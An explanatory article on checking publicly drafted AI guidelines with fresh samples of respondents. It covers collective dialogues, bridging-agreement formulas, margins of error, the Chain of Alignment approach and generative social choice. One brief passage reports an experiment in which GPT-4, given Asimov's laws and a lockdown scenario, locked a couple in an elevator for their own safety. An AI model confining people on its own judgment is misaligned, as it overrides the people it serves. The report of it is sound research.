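# Testing democratically guided AI outputs on new samples of the public

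## What is a fresh-sample approval check, and why ask new people?

Companies that build AI models write documents describing how the models should behave, such as when to refuse a request, how to treat a contested political question, and what to tell someone who describes a symptom. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is called a constitution. Since 2023, several projects have involved the public in drafting these documents. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) describes one in which around 1,000 US adults submitted over 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. Anthropic and its partner, the Collective Intelligence Project, then reworded the statements that had support across opinion groups as principles for training a model.

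Such a project ends with a text that people who took no part in producing it may not agree with. A fresh-sample approval check asks a group of these people, the fresh sample, what they think of the text. The participants whose views went into the text are the generation sample. The approval rate is the share of respondents who support the text, or who rate it at or above a stated level.

### Where the checks came from

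Much of the early work came from one grant programme. In May 2023 OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow, within the bounds of the law. OpenAI defined a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group exchanges opinions, deliberates and reaches a decision by a transparent method. Each team had to involve at least 500 participants and publish a report by October 2023. The results were not binding, and OpenAI said it cared less about the answers than about better methods of reaching them. It also warned applicants about "participation washing" (roughly, consulting people for show) and encouraged them to set metrics for judging their own methods, suggesting participant satisfaction, shifts in polarization and scalability. OpenAI did not suggest a vote by outsiders,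 but at least two of the teams held one.

A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts picked ten winners from nearly 1,000 applications across 113 countries, according to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024). OpenAI's *democratic inputs* repository lists the projects, which include a collection of cases for reasoning about AI behaviour as courts reason from precedent, small-group video calls with an AI facilitator, and a platform for African creative workers. The two teams most relevant to approval checks are Collective Dialogues, which wrote policies for AI assistants and put them to a public vote, and Generative Social Choice, which condensed many people's opinions into a few statements. When the grants ended, OpenAI formed a "Collective Alignment" team to build public input into its own models, and its later surveys continue that work.

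### The procedure, with a burnt hand

Suppose someone burns a hand on a frying pan and asks an AI assistant what to do. The assistant could give first-aid instructions or point to a doctor. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) set out to write rules for medical questions like this.

The organisers began with about 250 US residents in a collective dialogue, a moderated online session in which many people answer open questions in text and vote on one another's answers. They picked the answers that had support across demographic groups, and GPT-4 turned these into draft policy clauses. The organisers kept the best drafts and revised them with advice from doctors. Another 250 people then read and criticised the policy, and the organisers revised it again. Finally, 1,000 new people voted on the finished text, and 75% supported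 it.

The middle group of 250 belongs to the generation sample because its comments changed the wording, even though its members were also new to the project. A sample counts as fresh only if nothing its members say can change what they are rating. If the organisers had rewritten a clause after the final vote, they would have needed new voters for the new version.

Konya and colleagues stopped at the policy text. The full procedure adds a stage in which a model answers users' questions under the guidelines and new respondents rate its answers.

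### Why not ask the people who helped write it?

The main reason to ask new people is that the organisers fitted the text to the original participants' views, and some of that fit is luck. If 250 people vote on 40 candidate clauses, each of which exactly 60% of the public would support, chance will typically move each tally by about three points. If these errors are independent, the clause with the highest tally will show about 67% support on average. The expected figure for the same clause among 250 new people is 60%. The extra seven points arise because the same votes were used to choose the clause and to measure its support.

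Konya and colleagues, for example, built a pipeline that typically generated 30 to 40 clauses for each policy and ranked them partly by how much agreement the underlying answers had drawn. The team then chose 7 to 15 of them. Each participant had voted on only a small fraction of the answers, and a statistical model estimated the remaining votes, so the ranking was subject to estimation error as well as sampling error.

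Discussion also changes participants' views. Konya and colleagues asked participants, before and after the sessions that shaped the policies, whether the public has insights useful for guiding how AI assistants answer difficult questions. The share answering yes rose every time. People who have read the background material and weighed strangers' arguments no longer represent a public that has done neither. But fresh samples can be influenced too. The 1,000 final voters also received educational material and a list of reasons for and against the policy, and more of them supported the policy after reviewing it clause by clause than before.

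A third worry is that participants will judge the result generously because they helped produce it. This is plausible, but Konya and colleagues did not test it, and one of their results is some evidence against it. Of the people in the opening dialogues, 69% said they would trust the process to produce a policy reflecting informed public consensus, compared with 82% of the final voters. The comparison is loose because the final voters had a finished policy in front of them. Still, the fitting problem is a much stronger reason to ask new people.

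In some projects, the original participants never rate the finished output. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) used the opinions of 100 people to generate statements about abortion policy, and had a language model predict how each of them would rate the statements. A new group of 100 people were the first to rate the finished statements.

The generation sample can judge better than anyone else whether the drafters understood what its members meant. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a survey of about 1,000 people that led to changes in the Model Spec, acknowledges that the researchers did not take their final proposals back to participants, so their reading may not match what people intended. A project could reasonably check its proposals with both the original participants and a fresh sample.

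### The comparison with testing a statistical model

A flexible model will match even the chance patterns in the data used to build it, so statisticians test it on data they held back. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, asked a crowd to write criteria for good answers to particular prompts. The crowd had already seen the answers that the criteria would be used to score, so the researchers ran a separate validation study "to avoid train-test leakage", the statistical term for information from the building stage getting into the test.

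The design separates the effect of new answers from the effect of new people. For each prompt, people ranked the original study's favourite answer and two new rewrites of it. Of the raters, 685 had returned from the original study, where they had already seen the favourite, and 297 had never seen the prompts or the criteria. The criteria predicted both groups' preferences about equally well. Moving to new people can therefore reduce predictive accuracy only slightly, but the researchers had to recruit new people to find that out.

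The timing of the survey also matters, so an approval rate should be reported with its date. *What Should I Do?* (2026), a study of guidelines for software developers who use AI, surveyed an independent sample of developers a year after the guidelines were written, to see whether the advice had lasted while the tools changed. Many of the 2023 grant teams told OpenAI that public opinion on their questions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next.

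The analogy fails in two ways. First, held-out data comes with right answers, such as the price a house sold for, but approval votes do not. If a policy has 75% support, three in four people approve of it, but that doesn't make it correct. Second, data held back from a skewed collection is skewed in the same way. Konya and colleagues and Fish and colleagues recruited both their generation samples and their fresh samples through Prolific, an online platform where people sign up for paid studies. New respondents from that pool can reveal overfitting to the first group, but not a skew that the whole pool shares.

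### Guidelines, summaries and answers

"Approval" in these checks can refer to any of three things. Respondents may rate the text of a guideline, judging whether a model should follow it. They may instead rate a written summary of opinion, as when Fish and colleagues asked people how well a statement about abortion captured their own view. Those ratings don't imply anything about how an assistant should behave. Respondents may also rank an assistant's answers to users, as they did in the studies by Hitzig and colleagues and in OpenAI's 2025 survey. Participants in the OpenAI survey compared sample answers without reviewing the Model Spec.

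In most published checks, people rate guidelines or summaries, which are much easier to test than the AI's answers. Researchers can test a guideline by asking one question about one text. The answers it governs are unlimited in number, so to test those, researchers have to choose prompts, generate answers and defend their selection.

But people who approve of a rule may not approve of the answers given under it. In the medical policy, 75% of the fresh sample supported a clause telling the assistant to offer basic first-aid suggestions for minor injuries. Another clause, supported by 63%, said that for general medical inquiries the assistant should give no diagnosis or treatment advice, only a range of research-based information with links. If a voter who approved of both clauses burns her hand, as in the earlier example, and asks what to do, the assistant could treat her question as a minor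 injury and tell her to hold the hand under cool running water, or treat it as a general medical inquiry and give her links to several articles on burn care. She would probably hate the second answer, even though she voted for the rule behind it. *Policy Maps* (2024) describes a similar problem, in which a designer writes a rule for users who ask for medical advice and the model applies it to any question about medicine.

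In a stranger case, He and colleagues gave GPT-4 control of an imaginary elevator and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which begin by forbidding a robot to let a human come to harm. Few people would vote against that rule, but when the scenario added a deadly virus and a lockdown outside, the model's response was to lock a couple in the elevator for their own safety.

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much a judgment can depend on the way written principles are applied. They used the same lists of principles to decide which of two answers was better, once by giving a language model the whole list and once by applying each principle separately and taking a majority vote. The two methods agreed 73% of the time, where chance agreement would be 50%. The principles came from language models explaining existing preference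 data, and many were narrow or vague; a refined set raised agreement to 78%. The figure may differ for guidelines written by the public, but the problem probably remains. Even a long professional document leaves room for interpretation. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports that OpenAI models disagreed over requests where the Model Spec's instruction to assume good intentions conflicted with its safety principles.

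A sceptic might suspect that people approve of guidelines *because* they are vague, which lets each reader choose a meaning they like. Legislators use vagueness this way, as He and colleagues point out. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* and did not find it. They scored a text as ambiguous when raters disagreed about which concrete cases it permits. In four public discussions, on ride-hailing in Taiwan and climate policy in Austria, vaguer statements won no more support across opposing camps than clearer ones. In a British experiment with AI-written group statements, vaguer wording mostly turned strong agreement into mild agreement. The ambiguity scores in these datasets came from simulated raters, which matched human raters only moderately in the one test that compared them (a rank correlation of 0.48),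 so these findings weaken the suspicion but don't rule it out.

According to OpenAI's 2025 survey, a complete check would require asking people about both the proposed rule and its effects on the model's behaviour.

### How precise is an approval rate?

Whatever respondents rate, their number limits how finely anyone can read the result. The usual margin of error is

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

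where p is the approval rate as a fraction and n is the number of respondents. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between a random sample's figure and the true figure for the population, and about 95% of samples fall within 1.96 standard errors. For 75% approval among 1,000 people, p(1 − p) is 0.1875. Dividing by 1,000 and taking the root gives 0.0137, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.027, or about 2.7 points either way. The true figure plausibly lies between 72% and 78%.

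Approval estimates for small groups are much less certain. Konya and colleagues also reported support within demographic groups, some of which may have had little more than 100 members. An approval rate of 70% among 100 people has a margin of error of nine points.

The margin-of-error formula assumes that every member of the population had an equal chance of selection, which is not true of volunteers on a survey platform. Some of the grant teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more supportive of how models behave. Recruiting 10,000 such people instead of 1,000 would cut the margin of error to under one point but would not reduce this bias.

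## What happened when new respondents voted on guidelines from collective dialogues?

The medical policy in the burnt-hand example was one of three that Konya and colleagues wrote with members of the public in 2023. The other two covered questions about wars and conflicts and about vaccines, which the team chose as a difficult test because Americans were so divided about them. Each run took about two weeks, cost roughly $10,000 and ended with a vote by about 1,000 new people, 75% to 81% of whom supported the policy. A year later, some of the same researchers asked the public to vote on goals instead of rules, and support rose above 95%.

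### How answers became clauses

The first dialogue in each run had 250 or 300 participants, who took part by typing on Remesh, an online platform. They read an introduction to AI assistants and to the topic, compared experiences, weighed trade-offs, and then answered questions such as how an AI should handle requests for vaccine information when there is no medical consensus. Participants also voted on one another's answers. The organisers used these votes, and a model's estimates of the missing ones, to calculate the share of each demographic group that agreed with each answer.

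They ranked the answers by bridging agreement, which is the lowest agreement found in any group:

b = min(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

where a₁ is the share of the first group that agrees with the answer, a₂ the share of the second, and so on.

In the vaccine dialogue, for example, two of the answers each had 55% agreement overall. The first was that the AI should give people all available information and refer them to the CDC, the US public health agency. Agreement with it ranged from 46% among the youngest participants to 63% among the oldest. The second was that AIs "should just steer clear of the topic all together", and agreement ranged from 51% among women to 59% among men. Bridging agreement is an answer's lowest agreement in any of seven groups defined by age, religion and gender, so the second answer ranks higher, with 51% to the first's 46%. A third answer, that the AI should describe the debate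 and set out each side's arguments, also scored 51%. The formula scores each answer separately, so contradictory answers can get the same score, and somebody then has to choose between them.

The minimum is a blunt measure. It ignores the size of the groups, and the least agreeable group settles the result alone. Konya and colleagues therefore also propose a more general formula, a weighted average of the groups' agreement in which group j has the weight

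wⱼ = e^(α(b − aⱼ)) × sⱼ^β

Here sⱼ is the group's share of the population, and the organisers make a political choice when they set α and β. With α at 0 and β at 1, the result is overall agreement. As α grows, groups that agree less count for more, until only the lowest group's agreement matters. Suppose 90% agree with an answer in a group that makes up 80% of the population, and 40% agree in a group that makes up the other 20%. Overall agreement is 80% and the minimum is 40%, while setting α to 2 and β to 1 gives about 70%.

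The minimum is also sensitive to estimation errors, since one bad estimate for one small group can eliminate an answer. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) guarded against this in a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, described in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*. They added a second ranking method, adapted from Community Notes on the social network X, that could restore statements the minimum had ruled out.

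In the 2023 runs, GPT-4 summarised the highest-ranked answers to each question and drafted policy clauses from them, with two model clauses from the organisers as a guide to style. The software then looked for the answer that best justified each clause. GPT-4 rated how strongly that answer implied the clause, on a scale from 0 to 1 that the team calls entailment, and the software multiplied the two numbers:

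justification score = entailment × bridging agreement

One draft clause was that the AI should provide links to reputable medical sources and peer-reviewed studies. The best supporting answer was that if a user clearly intends to make a health decision based on vaccine information, the AI should prioritise reputable medical sources and stress the importance of consulting a professional. GPT-4 rated the entailment at 0.8 and the answer's bridging agreement was 0.6, so the clause scored 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. An entailment of 0.8 seems high, because the answer mentions neither links nor peer-reviewed studies and covers only users who are making a decision. The score is useful only for ranking clauses, and 0.48 does not mean that 48% of people will support this one. A clause in the final vaccine policy about giving sources with links won 92% support.

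The organisers used their own judgment to pick clauses from this ranking for the first draft. They then consulted experts found through their personal networks, including doctors, medical researchers, AI policy specialists and UN staff. The draft medical policy referred to "trusted sources" without defining them, and the doctors suggested ranking sources by the strength of their evidence. The organisers added a clause that puts medical societies' guidelines first, then analyses that pool many studies, then single randomised trials, then observational studies, and then doctors' opinions.

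The 250 or 300 people in the second dialogue criticised the revised policy and gave reasons for and against supporting it. The organisers changed the policy again and collected the reasons that drew the most agreement on each side into a short statement for the final voters.

### The final vote

The final voters read the background material, the statement of reasons, and an account of how the policy came about. They then voted on each clause and finally on the policy as a whole. They rated only the guideline text and saw no answers from an assistant.

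| Policy | Overall support | Bridging support | Least supportive groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 70% | Women, Black respondents, the non-religious, people with a high-school education or less |
| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 75% | Members of non-Christian religions |
| Vaccines | 78% | 72% | Republicans |

Bridging support applies the minimum formula to the final vote, so it is the lowest approval rate in any of 19 groups defined by age, gender, religion, race, education and political party. With that many groups, chance alone will pull the lowest figure down. If 19 separate groups of 300 people all had true support of 75%, the lowest result would typically be about 70%, which is the bridging figure for medical advice. This calculation is rough because the real groups overlap and vary in size, but a five-point gap between overall and bridging support is not by itself evidence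 that any group likes a policy less.

Some of the differences between groups are too large to be due to chance. About 500 men and 500 women voted on the medical policy, and 80% of the men and 70% of the women supported it. Among Democrats, 87% approved of the vaccine policy, compared with 72% of Republicans. That level of Republican support is still striking, although the respondents were more enthusiastic about AI than Americans in general, which may have inflated approval.

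The lowest level of support among demographic groups can only reveal disagreement that follows demographic lines. OpenAI reported that every session included a few people who felt strongly that it was wrong to stop AI assistants from answering certain questions, whatever the reason. The majority outvoted them each time. If these people were spread evenly across ages, parties and religions, their opposition would slightly lower support in every group without producing a low score in any of them.

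### Which clauses did people like?

Support for individual clauses ranged from 63% to 95%. A clause barring assistants from revealing information that could endanger people involved in a war, such as their addresses or political beliefs, was among the most popular, at 94%. A clause on giving instructions for urgent treatment such as CPR, after directing the user to emergency services, had 65% support. The clause ranking medical evidence, which doctors inspired, had 64%, the second-lowest score of the medical policy's eleven clauses, although the doctors may well have improved the policy.

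All three policies included a clause saying that the guidelines should be updated regularly as new issues arise and AI changes. OpenAI reported that the clause had average support of 85%. It is hard to object to, and it gives no guidance on how a model should answer a question.

This clause scored 92% in the policy on wars, 88% in the vaccine policy and 74% in the medical policy. Other clauses in the medical policy also scored lower than their close counterparts elsewhere. The clause ranking medical evidence won 73% in the vaccine policy, nine points more than in the medical one. A clause sending users to a medical professional won 94% in the vaccine policy, while the medical policy's version, which also had the AI explain that it was not a doctor, won 81%. The wording, topic and voters all differed between runs, so the cause is unclear. A ten-point difference between clauses from separate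 runs may have little to do with their content.

Support for a whole policy can be higher or lower than the average support for its clauses. The clauses on wars and conflicts averaged 85% support, four points more than the policy containing them, while the medical clauses averaged 72%, three points less than their policy. People may reject a policy over one clause even if they like nearly everything else in it, or accept it despite disliking a few clauses.

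In all three runs, support for the policy as a whole was higher after voters had rated the clauses than before. Konya and colleagues read this as a sign of deliberation. They may be right, since rating each clause forces people to think about what the policy contains. But someone who has just approved ten clauses out of eleven may also feel that rejecting the whole policy would be inconsistent, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. The organisers' script puts the overall vote after the clause votes, so the published figures of 75% to 81% are probably the later, higher ones.

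The method also makes high approval more likely by leaving out much of what people disagree about. The drafting starts from the answers with the broadest agreement, and Konya and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no direct way to handle questions that must be decided without consensus. An assistant will get such questions anyway. The 78% vote for the vaccine policy is good evidence that Americans share a fair amount of common ground on vaccine information, but much weaker evidence of how they would want an assistant to behave where they disagree.

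### Voting on goals and leaving the rules to experts

In 2024, some of the team concluded that they had been asking the public the wrong question. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) argue that a preference about how a model should behave mixes what people want with what they predict. In their example, Alice judges a model's replies to someone in a health crisis. She wants the person to survive, so she prefers the replies she thinks will help most. But she has no medical training, so her predictions may be wrong, and if they are, her choice of reply is a poor guide to what she wants.

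The appendix to *Chain of Alignment* puts this mathematically. In simplified form,

a person's rating of a rule = Σ (how much they want an outcome × how much they expect the rule to change its probability)

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes. Suppose the rule is to begin every reply to a distressed user with a hotline number, and Alice and another voter, Bob, care only about the user's survival, each giving it a weight of 1. Alice expects the rule to raise the chance of survival by two percentage points. Bob expects users to feel brushed off and close the chat, lowering it by one point. Alice's rating is +0.02 and Bob's is −0.01, so they vote in opposite ways although they want exactly the same thing.

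The solution in *Chain of Alignment* is to ask the public about the outcomes and let experts make the predictions:

the public's rating of a rule ≈ Σ (public support for an objective × experts' estimate of the rule's effect on it)

This is a good argument for asking about goals, but it doesn't guarantee that more people will agree, because mixing goals with predictions can also hide disagreement. A voter who wants people to rely on therapists and one who wants them to manage without could both support a rule about listing local therapists, if the second expects the list to discourage people from seeing one. Separating goals from predictions raises approval only where people agree more about the goals. They probably do when the topic is helping someone in a mental-health crisis, but this is less likely for abortion or immigration.

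The team tried the method on three kinds of mental-health conversation: requests for information, non-urgent problems, and emergencies in which someone might be seriously harmed. For each kind, about 300 people in a first dialogue proposed good outcomes, bad outcomes and values that a chatbot should respect. As in 2023, a language model drafted objectives from the answers with the highest bridging agreement, and seven mental-health experts revised them. About 300 more people then voted on the revised objectives.

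The objectives included helping the user avoid impulsive actions, preventing the user from developing harmful stereotypes about mental health, and showing compassion. Each of the three lists had overall support of between 96% and 98%, with a margin of error of two percentage points. Support in the least supportive demographic group was between 92% and 96%, depending on the list. An earlier mental-health policy from the 2023 process had 76% support, and the researchers suspect that support was higher this time because they separated wants from predictions.

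### Why was support so much higher?

According to the appendix, the roughly 300 people in the second dialogue voted on each objective, and the team kept those with more than 75% support overall and more than 66% in every demographic group. The reported 96% to 98% came from the same people. They were new to the project, but they were not strictly a fresh sample, because their votes decided which objectives were kept.

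This overlap probably made little difference. Participants voted on the whole list before the team removed anything, so the reported figure includes any objectives that later failed. Nobody voted on the final list, though it would probably have done at least as well. Chance moves a figure near 96% by only about two points in a sample of 300, far too little to explain a 20-point gap.

A bigger problem is that the earlier figure of 76% is for a single clause of the medical policy in the 2023 results, so the comparison is between one clause and a whole list of objectives. The clause told the assistant to respond kindly to someone in a mental-health crisis, suggest a counsellor or helpline, and provide contact details. It also came from the medical run, where near-identical clauses scored 9 to 18 points lower than elsewhere. Some rules in the other two policies won more than 90% support, even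 though the process didn't separate what people wanted from what they predicted.

Another, simpler explanation for the result is that people find general goals, such as compassion, easier to endorse than specific instructions. *Chain of Alignment* itself notes that "agreeing on objectives is easier than agreeing on policies", which fits either explanation.

The clause scores from 2023 provide a rough test. If disagreement comes from predictions, the clauses whose value depends most on what would happen next should have scored worst, and several did. Voters were lukewarm about CPR instructions, about asking unclear users whether they were in a life-threatening situation (67%), and about ranking medical evidence, though few people would reject the goals these clauses serve. But the clause on ranking evidence is also one of the most specific in the medical policy, so its specificity could also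 explain its score. The privacy clause on wars is more useful for separating the two explanations. It lists the kinds of information to protect and still won 94%, so specific rules can get high approval.

The experts' responses also support the researchers' account. The experts said whether they supported each proposed rule before working out how it would affect the objectives. The rules they supported were, if anything, slightly worse at distinguishing good answers from bad ones (an average correlation of −0.17). Their considered judgments about a rule's effects were somewhat more accurate (0.23). These correlations are weak and based on small sets of rules, but they suggest that even experts' first reactions to a rule are a poor guide to what it will achieve.

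The group's later work supports the simpler explanation. In their project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, Konya and colleagues say that agreement across divides is typically easier to find on bland or abstract statements than on concrete ones. About 120 people took part in the joint stage in 2024, in three groups: Jewish Israelis, Palestinians with Israeli citizenship, and Palestinians living in Gaza or the West Bank. They produced five messages to residents of the region, each supported by at least 84% of every group. A call to condemn violence and promote human dignity had at least 93% support in every group, while a demand to end the occupation and the expansion of settlements had the lowest figure, 84%. But a concrete call for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages reached 92%.

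The peacebuilders also ranked the messages by importance, and the rankings showed priorities that the approval rates did not. The demand about occupation and settlements ranked second despite having the least agreement, while recognition of both peoples' right to self-determination had the most agreement, at 96%, and ranked fourth. The participants voted on statements from their own dialogue, so the project did not test whether a new sample would approve them. Konya and colleagues suggest that future projects could hold the final vote among representative samples reached by telephone and in person.

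Dong and colleagues, a group that includes Konya, expected vague statements to win wider support by postponing disagreement until someone had to apply them to a case. As the previous section described, they did not find this effect. That result counts against only one version of the simpler explanation. The study compared rival proposals on the same issue, whereas *Chain of Alignment* moved from rules to goals. People can have a clear idea of what it means for a user to avoid impulsive actions and still disagree about what a chatbot should do to bring that about. The study also did not adjust for other differences between statements, such as their length.

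Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, set up 1,000 discussions in which AI agents, each representing a simulated person, drafted policies for governing large teams of AI agents. The simulated people were so easily satisfied that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. To get some disagreement, the researchers had the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for another. On privacy, for instance, the choices included limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data. Simulated people may be more agreeable than real ones, so this is weak evidence about a public vote. But the vote on mental-health objectives also lacked the kind of trade-off that the researchers added.

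That vote did not make people choose between goals that conflict. Participants ranked the good outcomes against one another and the bad outcomes against one another, but they did not rank a good outcome against a bad one. For non-urgent problems, one objective was that the user should feel validated and reassured, and another was that the user should not come away with a clinically inaccurate idea of mental health. If someone has diagnosed themselves with a disorder they almost certainly don't have and wants the chatbot to agree, it may not be able to both reassure and correct them, at least in its next reply. Two people could support both objectives and still want opposite replies, even if they agreed about what each reply would do.

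The higher support probably has both causes. People disagree about rules because they predict different effects, and the objectives removed that source of disagreement. But the objectives also removed much of the disagreement about priorities, which is a disagreement about what people want. A better test would show voters specific rules along with the experts' predictions of their effects. If support then came close to 96%, differing predictions would be the main cause.

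### From objectives to scored answers

The public's part ended with the vote on objectives. Mental-health experts then helped write 9 to 27 rules for each kind of conversation. For example, to show compassion, the chatbot should immediately acknowledge the user's distress. To help users avoid impulsive actions, it should not offer unsolicited advice on personal decisions, such as telling someone to break up with their partner.

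Several experts judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective. The researchers subtracted the share who said "hurt" from the share who said "help" and averaged the result over all the objectives for that kind of conversation. The averages ranged from 0.13 to 0.65 on a scale from −1 to 1, with a mean of 0.35. That mean is modest, but a rule written to serve one objective will do little for most of the others.

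These averages became the weights in an automated score. A language model, GPT-4o, rated how well an answer followed each relevant rule, from −1 for breaking it to 1 for following it:

score = Σ (adherence to the rule × the rule's weight) / Σ (the rule's weight)

An answer that follows a rule with a weight of 0.6 and breaks one with a weight of 0.2 scores (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.5.

To test the score, mental-health experts rated how well 65 chatbot answers served the objectives. Their ratings correlated with the automated scores at 0.841, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The score also did well at distinguishing answers that served the objectives from answers that worked against them, with an AUC of 0.964. This means that if one answer of each kind is picked at random, the one that served the objectives has about a 96% chance of getting the higher score.

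This is a strong result for a small test. With 65 independent answers, the margin of error on the correlation runs from about 0.75 to 0.90. The rules and the grader seem to account for most of the correlation, since giving every rule the same weight lowered it only to 0.833. The researchers describe both the people who helped write the rules and those who rated the answers as mental-health experts. Even if these were different people, their shared training may have made agreement more likely.

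*Chain of Alignment* goes further and calls the score a good estimate of how well an answer matches the public's will. That claim is much less justified. To derive the formula, the researchers treat public support as roughly 1 for every objective, so the support figures drop out. The score doesn't use the rankings either. The public's votes determine which objectives are on the list, but after that the score depends on the experts and GPT-4o.

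In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's technique for training a model on written principles, a language model judges answers against principles that are sometimes vague. Konya and colleagues object that such judgments can involve values, which takes power away from the public. The same objection applies to their own test, because deciding whether a reply is compassionate also involves values. A psychiatrist might find a brisk reply compassionate because it gets the user to a doctor quickly, while the user's mother might find it cold, even though both expect it to work. No members of the public rated the 65 answers, so the test doesn't show how often they would have agreed with the experts.

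The researchers also explored whether models could do some of the experts' work. GPT-4's judgments about which rules would help which objectives matched individual experts' judgments about as well as another expert's did, but not as well as the combined judgments of several experts. Konya and colleagues expect stronger models to do better, and argue that such models could replace the experts without reducing the public's control. That is plausible when a model only predicts what a rule will do, but a model that decides what counts as compassion is making the kind of judgment the researchers wanted to leave to the public.

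## What does a mathematical guarantee of representativeness promise?

Bridging support can miss a minority whose members share an opinion but no demographic trait. Fish and colleagues wanted a rule that protects every large enough group of people who agree, even if they have nothing else in common, and a procedure that provably follows that rule.

Their procedure produces a slate, a short list of written statements that together should represent the range of opinion among the participants. Choosing a slate resembles electing a committee, a standard problem in social choice theory (the mathematical study of voting). But a committee election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas the candidates here are all the statements a language model could write, which are too many to list on a ballot.

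Mathematicians can also prove very little about what a language model will write. Fish and colleagues therefore first assume that the model answers two kinds of query perfectly, and prove that a procedure using those answers is fair. Then they measure how well a real model answers the queries. They call this approach generative social choice. The proof will still hold for better models, which should come closer to meeting its assumptions. Until a model meets them exactly, though, the proof doesn't guarantee that any particular slate is fair.

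### The two queries

Participants can't rate a statement that nobody has written yet, so the model has to predict their ratings. The discriminative query does this:

DISC(i, α) = uᵢ(α)

where uᵢ(α) is person i's rating of statement α. In the abortion study, ratings ran from 0 ("very poorly") to 6 ("exceptionally"), according to how well the statement captured the person's view.

The generative query asks for a new statement:

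GEN(S, r) = the statement that maximises the r-th highest rating in group S

The query returns the statement whose r-th highest rating from the group is as high as possible. In a group of 20 people, setting r to 20 gives the statement whose lowest rating is as high as possible. Setting r to 5 considers only the five people who like a statement most, so the query may return one that the other 15 hate.

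### Balanced justified representation

The fairness rule is called balanced justified representation (BJR). Suppose n people are to have a slate of k statements. Assign each person one statement, so that every statement gets an equal share of the people (n/k, rounded up or down), and write ω(i) for person i's statement. The slate satisfies BJR if some assignment of this kind leaves no group S, statement α and rating level θ for which

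|S| ≥ n/k, and uᵢ(α) ≥ θ > uᵢ(ω(i)) for every person i in S

With 100 people and five statements, each statement represents 20 people. If 20 people would all rate some other statement at 5 or above, at least one of them must also rate their own assigned statement at 5 or above. The rule is demanding because the other statement can be anything anyone could write.

In another respect the guarantee is weak, because one satisfied member cancels the group's complaint and 19 people who agree have no claim at all.

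A slate can also have a high approval rate and fail BJR. Suppose 80 of 100 people hold one view, 20 hold the opposite view, and all five statements express the majority's view. Then 80 people approve of their assigned statement, but the other 20 could claim a statement of their own. If opinion is instead so scattered that no statement would appeal to more than 19 people, any slate satisfies BJR, even one that everybody dislikes.

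BJR is "balanced" in a way that an older rule, justified representation, is not, because the older rule lets each person count whichever statement on the slate they like best. Fish and colleagues give an example with three people and three places. Persons 1 and 2 both approve of statements α and α′, and person 3 approves of β and β′. The slate {α, β, β′} satisfies the older rule because everyone approves of something on it, but two-thirds of the people get one statement and the remaining third gets two. BJR assigns each statement to one person, so either person 1 or person 2 gets β or β′. Since n/k is 1 here, that person alone is a large enough group to object that they would prefer α′. The slate {α, α′, β} satisfies BJR.

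The gap can be wider on a longer slate. In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) point out that two very popular opinions may be enough to satisfy the older rule on a slate of seven, so the other five could be anything. They also note that a BJR slate can contain redundant opinions, and they propose an algorithm that looks for more variety. Whether redundancy is a fault depends on the reader. If 60% of people share a view, a policymaker can learn how common it is from seeing three near-identical statements out of five, but the repetition doesn't help someone who only wants to know what views exist.

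### Building a slate by hand

In each round, the procedure requests the statement that maximises the (n/k)-th highest rating among the remaining people, adds it to the slate, and removes the n/k people who rate it highest.

In a made-up case, a slate of two statements represents six people's views on what a chatbot should remember about its user, so each statement stands for three people. To keep the arithmetic short, the example allows only four possible statements.

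| Person | Remember everything | Remember only what I ask | Remember nothing | Use memory responsibly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Ben | 6 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Chloe | 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Dev | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Eva | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Finn | 0 | 2 | 6 | 3 |

In round one, the third-highest ratings in the four columns, from left to right, are 5, 4, 4 and 3, so "Remember everything" wins, and Ana, Ben and Chloe leave with it. Only Dev, Eva and Finn remain in round two, so the third-highest rating in each column is now the lowest. These ratings are 0, 2, 4 and 3, so "Remember nothing" wins.

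Dev would have preferred "Remember only what I ask", which he rates 5, compared with 4 for his assigned statement. But nobody else rates it 5, so he has no group to support him. Bridging support, with each person treated as a group, would have picked "Use memory responsibly", because everyone rates it 3 and at least one person rates each of the other statements below 3.

This always works, for the following reason. Suppose a group of at least n/k people would all rate some other statement at θ or above. When the first of them leaves, the whole group is still present at the start of that round, so the procedure could choose their statement, whose (n/k)-th highest rating is at least θ. The procedure chooses the statement whose (n/k)-th highest rating is greatest, so everyone who leaves in that round rates the chosen statement at θ or above. That includes the group member, so the group has no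 complaint. The argument fails if the model fails to find the best statement or wrongly predicts who likes it.

A stricter rule would let a group object whenever all its members prefer some other statement, without requiring a common level θ. Fish and colleagues show that sometimes no slate can satisfy this rule. For example, three people might rank three statements so that each statement is one person's favourite and a different person's second choice. Suppose there are two such trios, each with its own three statements, but the slate can hold only three statements in total. At least one trio then gets at most one of its statements, and two of its members will both prefer another.

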